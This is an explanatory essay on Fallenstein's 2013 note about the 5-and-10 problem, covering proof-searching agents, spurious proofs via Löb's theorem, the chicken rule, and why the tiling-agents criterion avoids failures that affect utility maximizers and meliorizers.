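# Fallenstein's note on the 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism

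## What the note is about: agents that act on proofs about themselves

The 5-and-10 problem is a puzzle in decision theory about a computer program that decides what to do by proving theorems about its own behaviour. The program can take either $5 or $10, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. Under some natural designs, it can find a valid proof that taking the $10 would leave it with less than $5, and therefore take the $5. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) asks which decision rules can fail in this way. Fallenstein finds that the problem can affect rules that compare actions with one another, even one that keeps a default action unless some alternative is provably better. The rule in a paper on "tiling agents" by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff avoids the problem because it requires a proof only about the action the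 agent takes.

The document is two pages long and isn't presented as polished work. Benja Fallenstein wrote it during or just after a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, held from 14 to 20 December 2013. MIRI announced it at the end of the month as one of seven brief technical reports. The others included Yudkowsky's "The Procrastination Paradox" and Fallenstein's construction of an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. Nik Weaver, who had written a reply to the tiling paper, attended the first day of the workshop and gave a tutorial on his reply.

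Fallenstein had been thinking about the problem for some time before writing the 2013 note. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev names Fallenstein as the first person to notice that spurious proofs cause trouble for updateless decision theory (UDT), the family of decision theories that Slepnev's proof-searching agents formalize. A spurious proof here is a valid proof that some action would have a bad result, where the statement is true only because the agent does not take that action. In the note, Fallenstein compares Slepnev's agents with the tiling rule and asks why only Slepnev's agents are at risk.

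### A program that reasons about its own output

The example uses two short programs, an agent and a world. The agent is deterministic and returns either 5 or 10. The world runs the agent and pays out that number of dollars, which we call U. The agent can read the source code of both programs, so it has complete information, and nothing is random.

The agent cannot find out what it will get by running the world, because the world would run the agent, which would run the world again, and the calculation would never finish. In so small a case, the agent could instead find where its own output goes in the world's code and put in 5, then 10. But that works only if the agent can recognise itself in the code, and people who work on these theories also want to handle worlds that contain a second copy of the agent, or a machine that predicts it, in code that looks quite different. So the agent searches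 for proofs about itself and the world. Its proof system, S, is a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

Before the agent can search for a proof, it has to be able to state the theorem, which mentions the agent's own source code. It can do this with a trick programmers call quining: the program stores a template of its code with one gap in it, and fills the gap with the template. It can't store its full text as a quotation, because it would have to be longer than itself. An English version of the trick is this instruction: Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction.

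Because the agent has its own code, it can form an *action statement* for each action a. This is the statement, in the language of arithmetic, that the agent's program halts and returns a. Fallenstein also writes the statement itself as a. Arithmetic can express it because a finished run of a program is a finite list of steps, which a single number can encode. The example has two action statements, 5 and 10. The formula 10 → U = 10 means that if the program halts and returns 10, then the payout is ten dollars. As long as the program halts, exactly one of the two action statements is true.

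S is *sound* if it proves only true statements about arithmetic and programs. For example, if a sound S proves that a program returns 10, then the program does return 10 when run. Soundness is stronger than consistency. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction", even though that axiom is false. Soundness matters here because Slepnev's failing agent uses a sound system, so we can't explain the 5-and-10 problem by saying that somebody gave the agent a false axiom.

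The trouble comes from what logicians mean by "if". In S, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. "If 9 is prime, then 9 is greater than 1,000" is therefore true, or as logicians say, *vacuously true*. There is a good reason for this convention. "Every multiple of 4 is even" should hold for all whole numbers, including 3, and for 3 it becomes "if 3 is a multiple of 4, then 3 is even". But people use "if" differently when they talk about choices. Suppose the agent returns 5. Then 10 → U = 1 and 10 → U = 1,000,000 are both true, but their truth has nothing to do with how much the agent would have got if it had taken the $10.

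Löb's theorem concerns statements about what S itself can prove. By this theorem, if S proves "if X is provable in S, then X", then S proves X. So S can prove "if X is provable in S, then X" only for those X that it proves anyway, even though someone who trusts S would accept it for every X. For example, take a sentence H that states that H is provable in S (the quining trick makes such sentences possible). S easily proves "if H is provable in S, then H", because H states just that. By Löb's theorem S then proves H, so H is provable and therefore true. It is hard to see how the proof of H connects to anything outside itself, and an agent raises the same worry when its proof about an action helps determine whether it takes that action.

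### The tiling criterion

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had a larger subject than $5 and $10. They were trying to describe an AI that can rewrite itself, or build other AIs, and keep its goals through the change. A tiling agent is an agent whose decision rule approves building successors of much the same design and with the same goal, so that the design repeats down the generations like a tile across a floor. Their rule, as Fallenstein restates it (without the subscripts that number the agents in the line), is:

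for every a in Acts: a ⟹ S ⊢ (a → G)

Acts is the set of actions open to the agent, G is the statement that its goal is achieved, and ⊢ means "proves". The agent takes an action only after finding a proof in S that taking it implies the goal. The inner arrow is part of the formula that S proves, so it is the logician's "if", which is true whenever its first part is false. The outer arrow is part of the designer's description of the agent and means that whenever the agent takes a, it has the proof. The criterion doesn't specify which action the agent should take when several meet it, or what the agent should do when none does.

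Fallenstein's smallest example has two actions, 0 and 1, and the agent achieves its goal if and only if it takes action 1. G is then the action statement 1. To take action 1, the agent needs a proof of 1 → 1, which is trivial in any proof system. To take action 0, it needs a proof of 0 → 1, meaning that if the program returns 0, then it returns 1. A program has only one output, so this is true only if the program does not return 0. If the agent found such a proof and returned 0 anyway, S would be unsound.

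People and most machines get by on good evidence, but long chains of self-modification give a reason to ask for proof. An agent that rewrites itself a thousand times needs each step to preserve its goal, and a small chance of error at every step adds up. *So you want to save the world*, Muehlhauser's list of open research problems in AI safety, quotes a summary by Daniel Dewey in which the reliability of formal proof is the reason for thinking that long chains of self-improvement are possible at all. *Tiling agents*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work first appeared, says that an agent can trust its successors if it can formally prove that their conclusions will be true.

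That turns out to be hard. Suppose a parent agent considers building a child with the same S, the same goal and the same criterion. Before it acts, the parent must prove in S that building the child leads to G. From the child's design, it can prove that whatever action b the child takes, the child will have found a proof in S of b → G. But the parent needs b → G itself. If it knew which action the child would choose, it could look for that proof directly, but the point of building a successor, especially a cleverer one, is to leave such choices until later. So the parent needs the general principle that whatever S proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out, because if S could prove "if X is provable in S, then X" for every X, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

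An agent has trouble approving a successor that relies on S, even though the agent itself relies on S for everything it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) still consider it a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the remark that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

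### Where the name comes from

Fallenstein's note links the phrase "5-and-10 problem" to the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2009 blog post "Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory". There, Gary Drescher described an agent that can take actions A1, A2, A3 and so on, with utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent rates A7 at 7, then considers A6 and reasons, "Suppose I choose A6. I maximize utility, and I know of an option worth 7, so A6 must be worth at least 7." But A6 is worth only 6. Drescher concluded that anyone who reasons from a hypothetical choice has to decide which known facts to keep and which to set aside. If the agent sets aside the fact that it maximizes utility, it can rate A6 correctly at 6.

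Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, answered that timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's own proposal, avoids this problem. When it evaluates an action, it treats the decision as independent of whatever led up to it, so supposing "I choose A6" gives no evidence about how good A6 is. Drescher agreed and replied that the example was only a simple illustration of the need for some such rule about what to hold fixed.

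The dollar version appears in the comments under *So you want to save the world*, where Luke Muehlhauser credits Drescher with a description of the problem that doesn't use the 5-and-10 example. One commenter illustrates the faulty reasoning with an agent that has to decide between $5 and $10. The agent supposes that it chooses $5. Since it is a money-optimizer, it infers that $5 must be more money than $10, and therefore that it should choose $5. This is Drescher's A6 with dollar amounts. *5 and 10*, another LessWrong wiki entry, repeats that version and adds one that relies on vacuous truth. There the agent reasons that $10 is worth more, so it will never choose $5. It concludes that "I choose $5" is false, and that a false statement implies anything, including that choosing $5 brings an enormous utility. So it chooses $5.

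An agent with a sound S cannot complete the argument in the wiki's second version, because it would have to prove that it will never choose $5 and then choose it, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post questioned a premise in much the same reasoning. To conclude "I will never choose $5", the agent assumes that its own axioms are consistent, which by Löb's theorem it cannot prove unless they are inconsistent. The commenter asked whether a way round Löb's theorem would also be a way round the 5-and-10 problem, and someone replied "Very likely yes". The tiling criterion suggests that the two problems are less closely related, since it runs into the Löbian obstacle but, according to Fallenstein's argument, avoids the 5-and-10 problem.

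Fallenstein's version reverses the wiki's argument. The agent proves that if it takes the $10, its payout will be 1, so it takes the $5. Since it does not take the $10, the "if" part of what it proved is false, which makes the whole statement true. There is no error in S or in the proof.

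## How comparing actions by proof can lead an agent to take $5

The decision rule that Fallenstein criticises is three years older than the note. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wanted to explain how a deterministic program can choose between several options when it can only ever return one of them. Slepnev's agent does the following:

1. It searches through proofs in S, up to a maximum length, for theorems of the form a → U = n, where a is an action and n is a number.
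2. It picks the theorem with the highest n.
3. It returns the action in that theorem.

Given a choice between $5 and $10, the agent should prove that if it takes $5, then its utility U is 5, and that if it takes $10, then U is 10. Both statements follow from the world's code. The agent then takes the $10.

### Why the rule often works

Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in decision theory. One of two boxes always contains $1,000. A perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other box if the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent can take just that box (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). In Slepnev's version the predictor runs the agent's code, so the world runs the same program twice, once to fill the boxes and once to make the choice. Both runs must give the same output, so S can prove, without using any details of how the agent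 works, that action 1 implies a payout of $1,000,000 and action 2 implies a payout of $1,000. The agent therefore takes the single box and gets $1,000,000.

Since the agent returns 1, the theorem about action 2 is only vacuously true. The agent makes the "if" part of the theorem about action 1 true by taking that action, so if S is sound, the payout must be the one in the theorem. An overestimate of an action's payout therefore can't lead the agent to take that action. Suppose S proved, within the length limit, that taking both boxes brings a billion dollars. The agent would take both boxes and get only $1,000, which would make the theorem false, so a sound S has no such proof.

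The agent itself can't use this argument to prove that it will not take both boxes, because it would again have to assume that S is consistent.

Nothing similar protects the agent from underestimates. If the agent rejects an action because of a theorem that the action leads to a low payout, it never makes the "if" part true, so the theorem can't turn out false. A commenter under Slepnev's post noted that a claim about what would have happened after a rejected action "has no clear meaning" here beyond its role in the search. The commenter then imagined an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs, in a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose the agent's probability function gives 99% each to "action 1 implies a payout of 1" and "action 2 implies a payout of 5". The agent takes action 2, which makes both statements true, so we couldn't catch the bad function by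 checking how much probability it gives to false statements.

In the example with $5 and $10, an underestimate does no harm if the agent also finds the natural theorem. Suppose it proves both 10 → U = 1 and 10 → U = 10. Because it goes by the highest number, it will take the $5 only if it also proves that the $5 brings at least 10, which it can't do if S is sound. The 2010 rule is therefore safe in this example as long as the length limit is high enough to allow the natural proofs. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this limit a "magic constant" because the world's program alone doesn't determine what it should be. An agent without a limit needs some other rule for when to stop, and if it stops at the first theorem it finds for each action, that theorem may be spurious.

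### A valid proof that costs the agent $5

Two members of the forum, Vladimir Nesov and orthonormal, asked for a formal version of Fallenstein's worry about spurious proofs. Slepnev provided one on 25 March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. There are three programs:

- **U** is the world. It runs the agent, and returns 5 if the agent's output is 1 and 10 otherwise.
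- **A** is the agent. It receives a proof and checks that the proof is valid. If the proof establishes, for some action a and number u, that A = a implies U = u and A ≠ a implies U ≤ u, then a is apparently the best action and A returns it. If the proof fails the check, A tries to solve the problem some other way.
- **Q** is the program that supplies the proof.

Slepnev needs Q because the proof has to be about what the agent does when it receives that same proof. Since a proof can't contain a full copy of itself, it can instead contain the code of a short program that generates it.

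Q searches for a proof of one particular statement, X:

X: A = 1 implies U = 5, and A ≠ 1 implies U ≤ 5.

It goes through all the proofs in S, one after another, and stops only if it reaches a proof of X. (X refers to Q and Q refers to X, which the quining trick allows.) X looks false, because the world pays 10 for any action other than 1. It would indeed be false if the agent returned 2. But suppose that X is provable in S:

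1. Q eventually reaches a proof of X and hands it to A.
2. A finds that the proof is valid and has the right form, so it returns 1.
3. U returns 5.
4. The first half of X is now true, because A = 1 and U = 5. The second half is vacuously true, because "A ≠ 1" is false.

So if X is provable in S, X is true. This argument uses only the code of the three programs, and S can carry it out, so S proves "if X is provable in S, then X". By Löb's theorem, S proves X. Q finds the proof, A returns 1, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

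S is sound, the proof is valid, X is true, and the agent correctly predicts its payout. S also proves the natural theorem that A = 2 implies U = 10 and A ≠ 2 implies U ≤ 10, which follows directly from the world's code. The agent misses the $10 because it finds the proof of X first. If Slepnev had designed Q to look for the natural theorem instead, the agent would have returned 2 and received 10.

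In a comment under *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Nesov attributed the problem to Q's refusal to accept natural proofs. An ordinary search would accept any proof of the right form, so it might find the natural proof before the proof of X. We could then no longer tell from the code that if X is provable, it is true, and the argument from Löb's theorem would fail.

Slepnev warned that a designer could build such an agent by accident. Suppose the world runs a long and complicated computation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof gets longer because it has to cover that computation, while the spurious proof stays about the same length because it can leave out the part of the program that the agent never reaches. If the designer makes the agent look first at actions that probably have short proofs, the agent could then find the spurious one. If the long computation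 ended in 0 instead of 10, the same agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof.

It is unclear whether an agent that simply tries proofs in order of length would be safe. Orthonormal asked whether someone could write a world in which such an agent finds a chosen spurious proof first, and Slepnev didn't know. Another commenter proposed several worlds that run their own proof search and set the payout based on the result, but Slepnev found gaps in the arguments.

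The answer is clearer for an agent that can find out at once whether S proves a given statement. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with known search order* (2014), a MIRI report, studies agents that try possible payouts for each action in a fixed order and record the first payout n for which S proves a → U = n. The order is part of the agent's code, so S can prove facts about it. Take an agent that tries 5 first for the $5, and 0 first for the $10. If S proves that the agent takes the $5, then S also proves that it doesn't take the $10, and hence that 10 → U = 0. The agent then records 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, so it takes the $5. S can prove this whole implication, that if S proves the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves that the agent takes the $5, and so the agent does. This result comes from an unlucky search order and doesn't require a program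 like Q. If the agent tried 10 first for the $10, it would record 10 and take the $10.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Fallenstein's note cites two repairs, both by Slepnev with help from Nesov. The December 2011 version gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program ever halts. A program that searches for a proof of some statement halts only if there is one, so the oracle lets the agent find out what S proves without any limit on length. The agent then works like this:

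1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action a, it takes a at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, it finds a number u such that S proves a → U = u. If there is no such number for some action, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest u.

The instruction in step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had worked it out that April, phrasing it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If S is sound, the agent never acts on this rule, because if S proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would take it, and S would have proved a falsehood.

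The chicken rule is enough to exclude spurious proofs if S is sound. Suppose S proved 10 → U = 1. S also proves 10 → U = 10 from the world's code. Since the payout can't be both 1 and 10, S could combine the two theorems to prove that the agent does not take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so S would be unsound. A sound S therefore proves at most one payout for each action, which here is the one that follows from the world's code. The agent finds 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10, so it takes the $10.

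We can use this argument to predict what the agent will do, but the argument can't be carried out in S, because it assumes that S is sound. This is fortunate, because if S could prove that the agent takes the $10, it could also prove that the agent does not take the $5, and the chicken rule would then make the agent take the $5.

No real computer has a halting oracle. Slepnev (2012), in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, found a way to do without one, and without choosing a length limit in advance:

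1. The agent searches until it has at least one theorem of the form a → U = u for each action a.
2. It takes L, the length of the longest proof it has found, and searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that it does not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest u.

Suppose the agent finds a proof of 10 → U = 0 in step 1. That proof is probably longer than the world's source code, because it has to state a theorem about that code. A limit of 10^L is then easily large enough to allow the natural proof that 10 → U = 10, and a proof combining the two to show that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would find this combined proof in step 2 and take the $10, which is impossible if S is sound. So the agent can't have found the spurious proof in step 1.

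A reader asked whether L + 1 would work instead of 10^L. Nesov replied that a competing theorem about the same action might then have a proof only ten steps longer, and that such a small difference would be a poor reason to prefer the shorter proof. With 10^L, any competing proof has to be enormously longer.

This argument fails if the natural proof is exponentially longer than a spurious one. Slepnev thought one could probably construct such a world, but hadn't found an example. The warning about long computations, which came five days later, describes one way the gap between the two proofs could grow. The agent can also succeed with one version of the world's program and fail with another that returns the same value. Slepnev didn't mind this, because the two versions can still pose different decision problems.

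### What the repairs cost

Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent with the chicken rule seems to deliberately sabotage its own self-knowledge. However simple the agent is, a sound S can't prove that it won't take a particular action, because the agent would respond to that proof by taking the action. By contrast, if an ordinary program always returns 5, S can prove that it does.

The same report contains a result that makes the sabotage harder to avoid, though it covers only a simple class of agents, those that try payouts in a known order. For these agents, the only search order that guarantees the best available payout in every world is to try the highest possible payout first for every action. This has much the same effect as the chicken rule. If S proved that the agent does not take some action, it would prove every payout for that action, including the highest. The agent would then take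 that action, or another that S also proves brings the highest payout, so either the agent really gets the highest payout or S is unsound.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent of this kind, which looks for a proof that it can get the best outcome, then the next best, and so on. This procedure works well when the agent reasons about itself, but it can fail when used to find the best action for a different program, such as one that always returns Low. Suppose High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. S proves that the program never returns Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it picks Med. This causes no contradiction in S, because the program still returns Low whatever the procedure picks. The chicken rule and similar rules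 work only because the agent can act against a proof about itself.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different objection, using an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. From a brain scan, we might prove that the agent will picture 5 without first proving anything about its choice. If it chose 10, it would picture 10, which is a contradiction, so we could prove any consequence of choosing 10. The post concludes that the chicken rule doesn't help, because nobody has proved directly that the agent won't choose 10. I don't think this objection works against the 2011 agent, because the contradiction gives a proof that the agent doesn't choose 10, and the oracle would find that proof if S had the same information. It is a better objection to agents that check only some of what S proves. The post also calls the rule a hack, because it forbids one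 kind of contradiction without defining what would happen if the agent did something else.

Benson-Tilsen also worries that an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the chicken rule. Nobody had shown that such an agent would keep the rule, which matters for tiling agents.

The chicken rule also has no straightforward version for agents that use probabilities. Such an agent would estimate an action's payout by conditioning on taking that action. If it is certain that it won't take the action, the condition has probability zero, and the usual formula divides by zero. The obvious counterpart of the rule is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen points out that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction.

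A commenter under Slepnev's 2012 example suggested making the agent slightly random, so that it has some chance of taking every action. Slepnev replied with Newcomb's problem, where the agent's program runs once for the prediction and once for the choice. If both runs use the same random numbers, the designer has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to work out for itself. If they use separate random numbers, the agent learns nothing about the prediction from a random slip in the choice, and it still has to work out by logic how the two runs are connected.

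## Which decision rules are safe: the note's argument

An agent that uses the chicken rule still compares actions, and the rule is meant to keep spurious proofs out of the comparison. Fallenstein's note is about finding rules that don't need the comparison, because spurious proofs are unavoidable. When an agent returns 10, its run has finitely many steps, so S can prove that the program returns 10 by going through them. S then also proves that the program doesn't return 5, and so it proves 5 → U = n for every number n. The same is true of every action the agent rejects, even if S is sound.

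A proof that lists every step of the agent's run can't affect the agent's decision, because it is longer than anything the agent could have read during that run. Löb's theorem is dangerous because it can supply a much shorter proof. Even a short proof can only mislead an agent whose decision rule relies on a claim about an action the agent doesn't take.

### The tiling criterion

An agent that follows Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's criterion achieves its goal whenever it acts, as long as S is sound:

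1. The agent takes a, so it has found a proof in S of a → G.
2. S proves only true statements, so a → G is true.
3. The agent has taken a, so the action statement a is true.
4. Therefore G is true, which means that the agent achieves its goal.

No other action appears in the argument. Step 3 is the step a comparing agent can't copy, because the action statement for a rejected action is false.

Suppose, though, that S proves that the agent does not take the $10. S then proves 10 → G for any goal G, even winning a billion dollars, and the criterion accepts that proof. But taking the $10 would make S unsound, just as with the chicken rule, so an agent with a sound S never acts on such a proof. If the agent searches without limit and takes the first action for which it finds a proof, it must have found a proof for some other action first, and that action achieves the goal. Such an agent has something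 like the chicken rule built in, because the criterion permits any action that S proves the agent won't take.

Self-fulfilling proofs are harmless here too. Even if Löb's theorem supplies a proof of a → G, and a → G is true only because the agent acts on that proof, the agent still achieves G.

The criterion guarantees only that the actions it permits achieve the goal, so if the goal is to have at least one dollar, the agent may take the $5. The agent may also find no proof for any action, because the proofs are too long for its search or because S is too weak. The criterion then permits no action, even if one would have achieved the goal. The four steps also assume that S is sound, which the agent can't prove in S, so they don't remove the Löbian obstacle.

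### Satisficers

A satisficer takes any action that reaches a fixed level of utility. Fallenstein points out that this is the tiling criterion with a goal such as U ≥ 7. In the choice between $5 and $10, S easily proves 10 → U ≥ 7 from the world's code, so the agent can take the $10. It can't take the $5, because it would need a proof of 5 → U ≥ 7, and taking the $5 would make that statement false.

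With a threshold of 4, S proves both 5 → U ≥ 4 and 10 → U ≥ 4, so the agent may take either. If it takes the $5, it has done what the designer asked and has no false belief about what the $10 would bring, so it has not fallen into the 5-and-10 problem. With a threshold of 12, the agent takes nothing, although $10 was available. If it found a proof of 10 → U ≥ 12 and acted on it, it would get only $10, and S would be unsound.

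Any threshold above 5 and up to 10 gives the right answer here, but the designer can only choose one by already knowing roughly what the best action yields.

### Maximizers

Slepnev's agent can fail because it must assign a utility to every action, including the ones it will reject. Fallenstein concludes that the problem arises because the agent is a utility maximizer.

That diagnosis is a little too broad, because an agent can aim for the maximum without relying on a claim about a rejected action. Take a satisficer that starts with a threshold of 12 and lowers it by one whenever a search finds no proof. It finds nothing it can act on at 12 or 11, but at 10 it proves 10 → U ≥ 10 and takes the $10. It has maximized its payout by relying on one theorem, which is about the action it took. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure of trying for the best outcome first works in much the same way. The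 method needs a highest possible payout to start from and enough time at each level to find the natural proof. If the agent gives up too early at 10, it may go down to 5 and accept the $5.

Fallenstein then considers whether the problem matters in practice. Realistic agents usually can't find the best action, much less prove it is the best, and the tiling paper likewise describes perfect utility maximization as impossible in all but the most trivial situations. So the 5-and-10 problem might seem to affect only idealized agents that nobody will build.

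One difficulty with dismissing it is that practical agents often approximate ideal ones. A commenter under *What a reduction of "could" could look like* contrasted this with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The length of a route doesn't depend on the program that found it, so we can measure how far a quick, imperfect method falls short of the best route. Slepnev's model uses the agent's own search for proofs to define what would happen if the agent took some action, so it is less clear what an imperfect agent should approximate. Slepnev replied that most of these proofs need only the places where the world's program calls the agent, not how the agent works. That is true of natural proofs, but a spurious proof depends on how the agent works.

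### Meliorizers

The note's main warning is about a more modest kind of agent called a meliorizer. A meliorizer takes a default action unless it finds a proof, within a time limit, that some other action is better. It doesn't have to find the best action or prove that any action is optimal.

In S, though, U is a single number, the payout the agent actually gets, and S has no separate term for the payout the default would have given. Fallenstein therefore expresses the comparison in the obvious way. The agent leaves its default d for another action a when it finds proofs of a → U = m and d → U = n, with m greater than n. The second statement is about d, the action the agent is about to reject.

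Let the default be the $10 and the alternative the $5. The natural theorems, 5 → U = 5 and 10 → U = 10, give no reason to switch. But if the agent proves 10 → U = 1 instead, it takes the $5. Fallenstein remarks that Slepnev's construction in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* is easy to adapt to this case, but doesn't write out the adaptation. The following is a reconstruction. It again uses three programs:

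- **U** is the world. It runs the agent and pays out the number of dollars the agent returns.
- **A** is the meliorizer. It asks Q for a proof. If the proof is valid and establishes 5 → U = m and 10 → U = n, with m greater than n, A returns 5. Otherwise it returns the default, 10.
- **Q** searches all proofs in S of up to k characters for a proof of X, and hands over the first one it finds. If it finds none, it reports that it has failed.

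X: 5 implies U = 5, and 10 implies U = 1.

Suppose that X has a proof within the limit:

1. Q finds a proof of X and hands it to A.
2. A checks the proof. Since 5 is greater than 1, it returns 5.
3. The world pays 5.
4. The first half of X is true, because the agent took the $5 and got 5. The second half is vacuously true, because the agent did not take the $10.

So if X has a proof of at most k characters, X is true, and S can prove this from the code of the three programs.

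Slepnev could finish here with Löb's theorem, because Slepnev's Q searches without a limit. A meliorizer has to stop searching at some point, or it could never fall back on its default. This leaves a gap in the argument, because S has proved "if X is provable, then X" only for proofs of up to k characters, and X might have only longer proofs. Q's search would then fail, and the agent would take the $10 and make X false.

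Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of the theorem that closes this gap. The statement X depends on the limit k. Suppose S proves, for all k at once, that if X has a proof within the limit, then X is true. Then, under some technical conditions on the proof system, S proves X for every k above a certain size. The proof for any particular k is short because it only has to apply a general theorem to k, which takes about log k digits to write down. For a large enough k, the proof therefore fits within the limit, so Q finds it and the agent takes the $5.

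If k is too small for Q to find any proof of X, the agent keeps its default and gets the $10. Letting the agent search for longer can therefore make it worse off.

This is hard to believe at first, because intuition suggests that a meliorizer will find no reason to give up its $10. The same intuition misleads people about one of Critch's own examples, a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates only if it finds a proof of up to k characters that its opponent will cooperate. For large k, two FairBots both find the proof and cooperate. Most people expect them to defect, because each seems to need a proof about the other before either can cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, without giving hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

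In Slepnev's original example, an ordinary search might have protected the agent by finding the natural proof first. The meliorizer has no such protection. Suppose we remove Q and let the agent search all proofs of up to k characters itself, accepting any that would justify a switch. The natural theorems rank the default higher, so they never end the search. Only a spurious proof can end it, and any such proof makes the agent take the $5, its only alternative to the default. So it is still true, and provable in S, that if X has a proof within the limit, then X is true. Critch's theorem applies as before, so with a large enough limit this agent also takes the $5. This goes further than Fallenstein, who argues only that a meliorizer can fail.

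The argument holds whatever the default pays, so the agent's loss can be as large as we like. If the default is worth a million dollars, we can replace X with "5 implies U = 5, and 1,000,000 implies U = 1". The agent still takes the $5, and the part of the world's program that pays out the million never runs. The loss is now $999,995. Benson-Tilsen found that agents that try payouts in a known order can also pass over an action worth any amount if the order is bad.

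A default is meant to ensure that the agent never does worse than it would have done by taking the default, but the rule does not ensure this. As with Slepnev's agent, soundness guarantees only the value proved for the action taken, not the one proved for the default.

A more careful meliorizer could finish its search and, like Slepnev's 2010 agent, use the highest payout it had proved for the default. It would then keep the $10 if the natural proof about the default is short enough to find.

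### Keeping the present code as the default

The obvious default for a program that can rewrite itself is to leave its code unchanged. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that uses this default. One part works on the problem at hand while another searches for proofs. The program rewrites itself only when it has proved that doing so now has higher utility than leaving the code alone. Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is the best available, assuming the axioms are consistent, because the value of leaving the code alone already includes any better rewrite that the search might find later. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) applies the same theorem to language models that improve themselves.

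If the machine compared "if I rewrite, U = m" with "if I keep my code, U = n", the argument about the million dollars would apply to it, and it could replace good code with bad code because of a valid proof. The careful meliorizer's method might not help, because the value of the present code depends on everything that code would later do, including which proofs it would act on. A natural proof of that value could be very long, and the Löbian obstacle may make it impossible. A spurious proof doesn't need to cover this later behavior, because the agent never reaches it.

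Schmidhuber's theorem has a different form, however. The machine has a switch bit, which it sets to 1 when it rewrites itself. The theorem compares the utility of the machine's state at a given moment with the bit replaced by 1 and with the bit replaced by 0. This comparison contains no conditional that could be vacuously true. The rules of the hardware determine what follows from either state, including the one that never occurs. As long as the axioms also determine the utility of that state, the reconstructed proof does not apply to the machine.

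The drawback is that the comparison changes one bit in one machine and leaves the environment as it was. If the environment contains a copy of the machine, or a prediction of what it will do, the comparison ignores the logical connection between that copy or prediction and the machine. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that compared its options this way would treat the contents of the boxes as fixed, take both, and get $1,000. Benson-Tilsen notes a similar trade-off for proof-searching agents, which could correctly work out the utility of each possible policy without mentioning their own output, but would then no longer model agents that recognise their copies by logic.

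### Comparing with a fixed number

Another possible escape is to replace the claim about the default with a number c, chosen by the designer. The agent leaves its default only if it proves a → U > c, which makes it a satisficer with a default action. If the default is to take the $10 and c is 10, the agent would need a proof that taking the $5 brings more than $10 in order to switch. It keeps the default and gets $10. The soundness argument for the tiling criterion covers every case in which the agent switches, so the agent always gets more than c when it switches.

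This guarantees that the agent never does worse than its default only if c is at least as high as the default's real value. If the default pays $10 but the designer mistakenly sets c to 3, the agent can prove 5 → U > 3 and may take the $5 instead. Setting c too high does less harm. If the default pays $5, the alternative pays $10 and c is 20, the agent misses the improvement but still gets $5.

So the designer needs a reliable upper bound on the default's value, and can't get it from the agent's own proofs of "if I take the default, then U = n". Finding a bound may be easy when the default is a $10 bill. It is much harder when the default is to keep running the current code, and there may be no suitable fixed number if other programs predict the agent's choice and change the default's value.

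## The problem in later work on embedded agency and tiling

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, cites Fallenstein's note and a 2017 post by Garrabrant as sources for the 5-and-10 problem. It does not cite the note for its defence of the tiling criterion. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), a MIRI report, discusses much the same problem but refers readers to Benson-Tilsen rather than to Fallenstein's own note. *Understanding Trust* (Demski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tiling, cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper and *Embedded Agency* but not the note.

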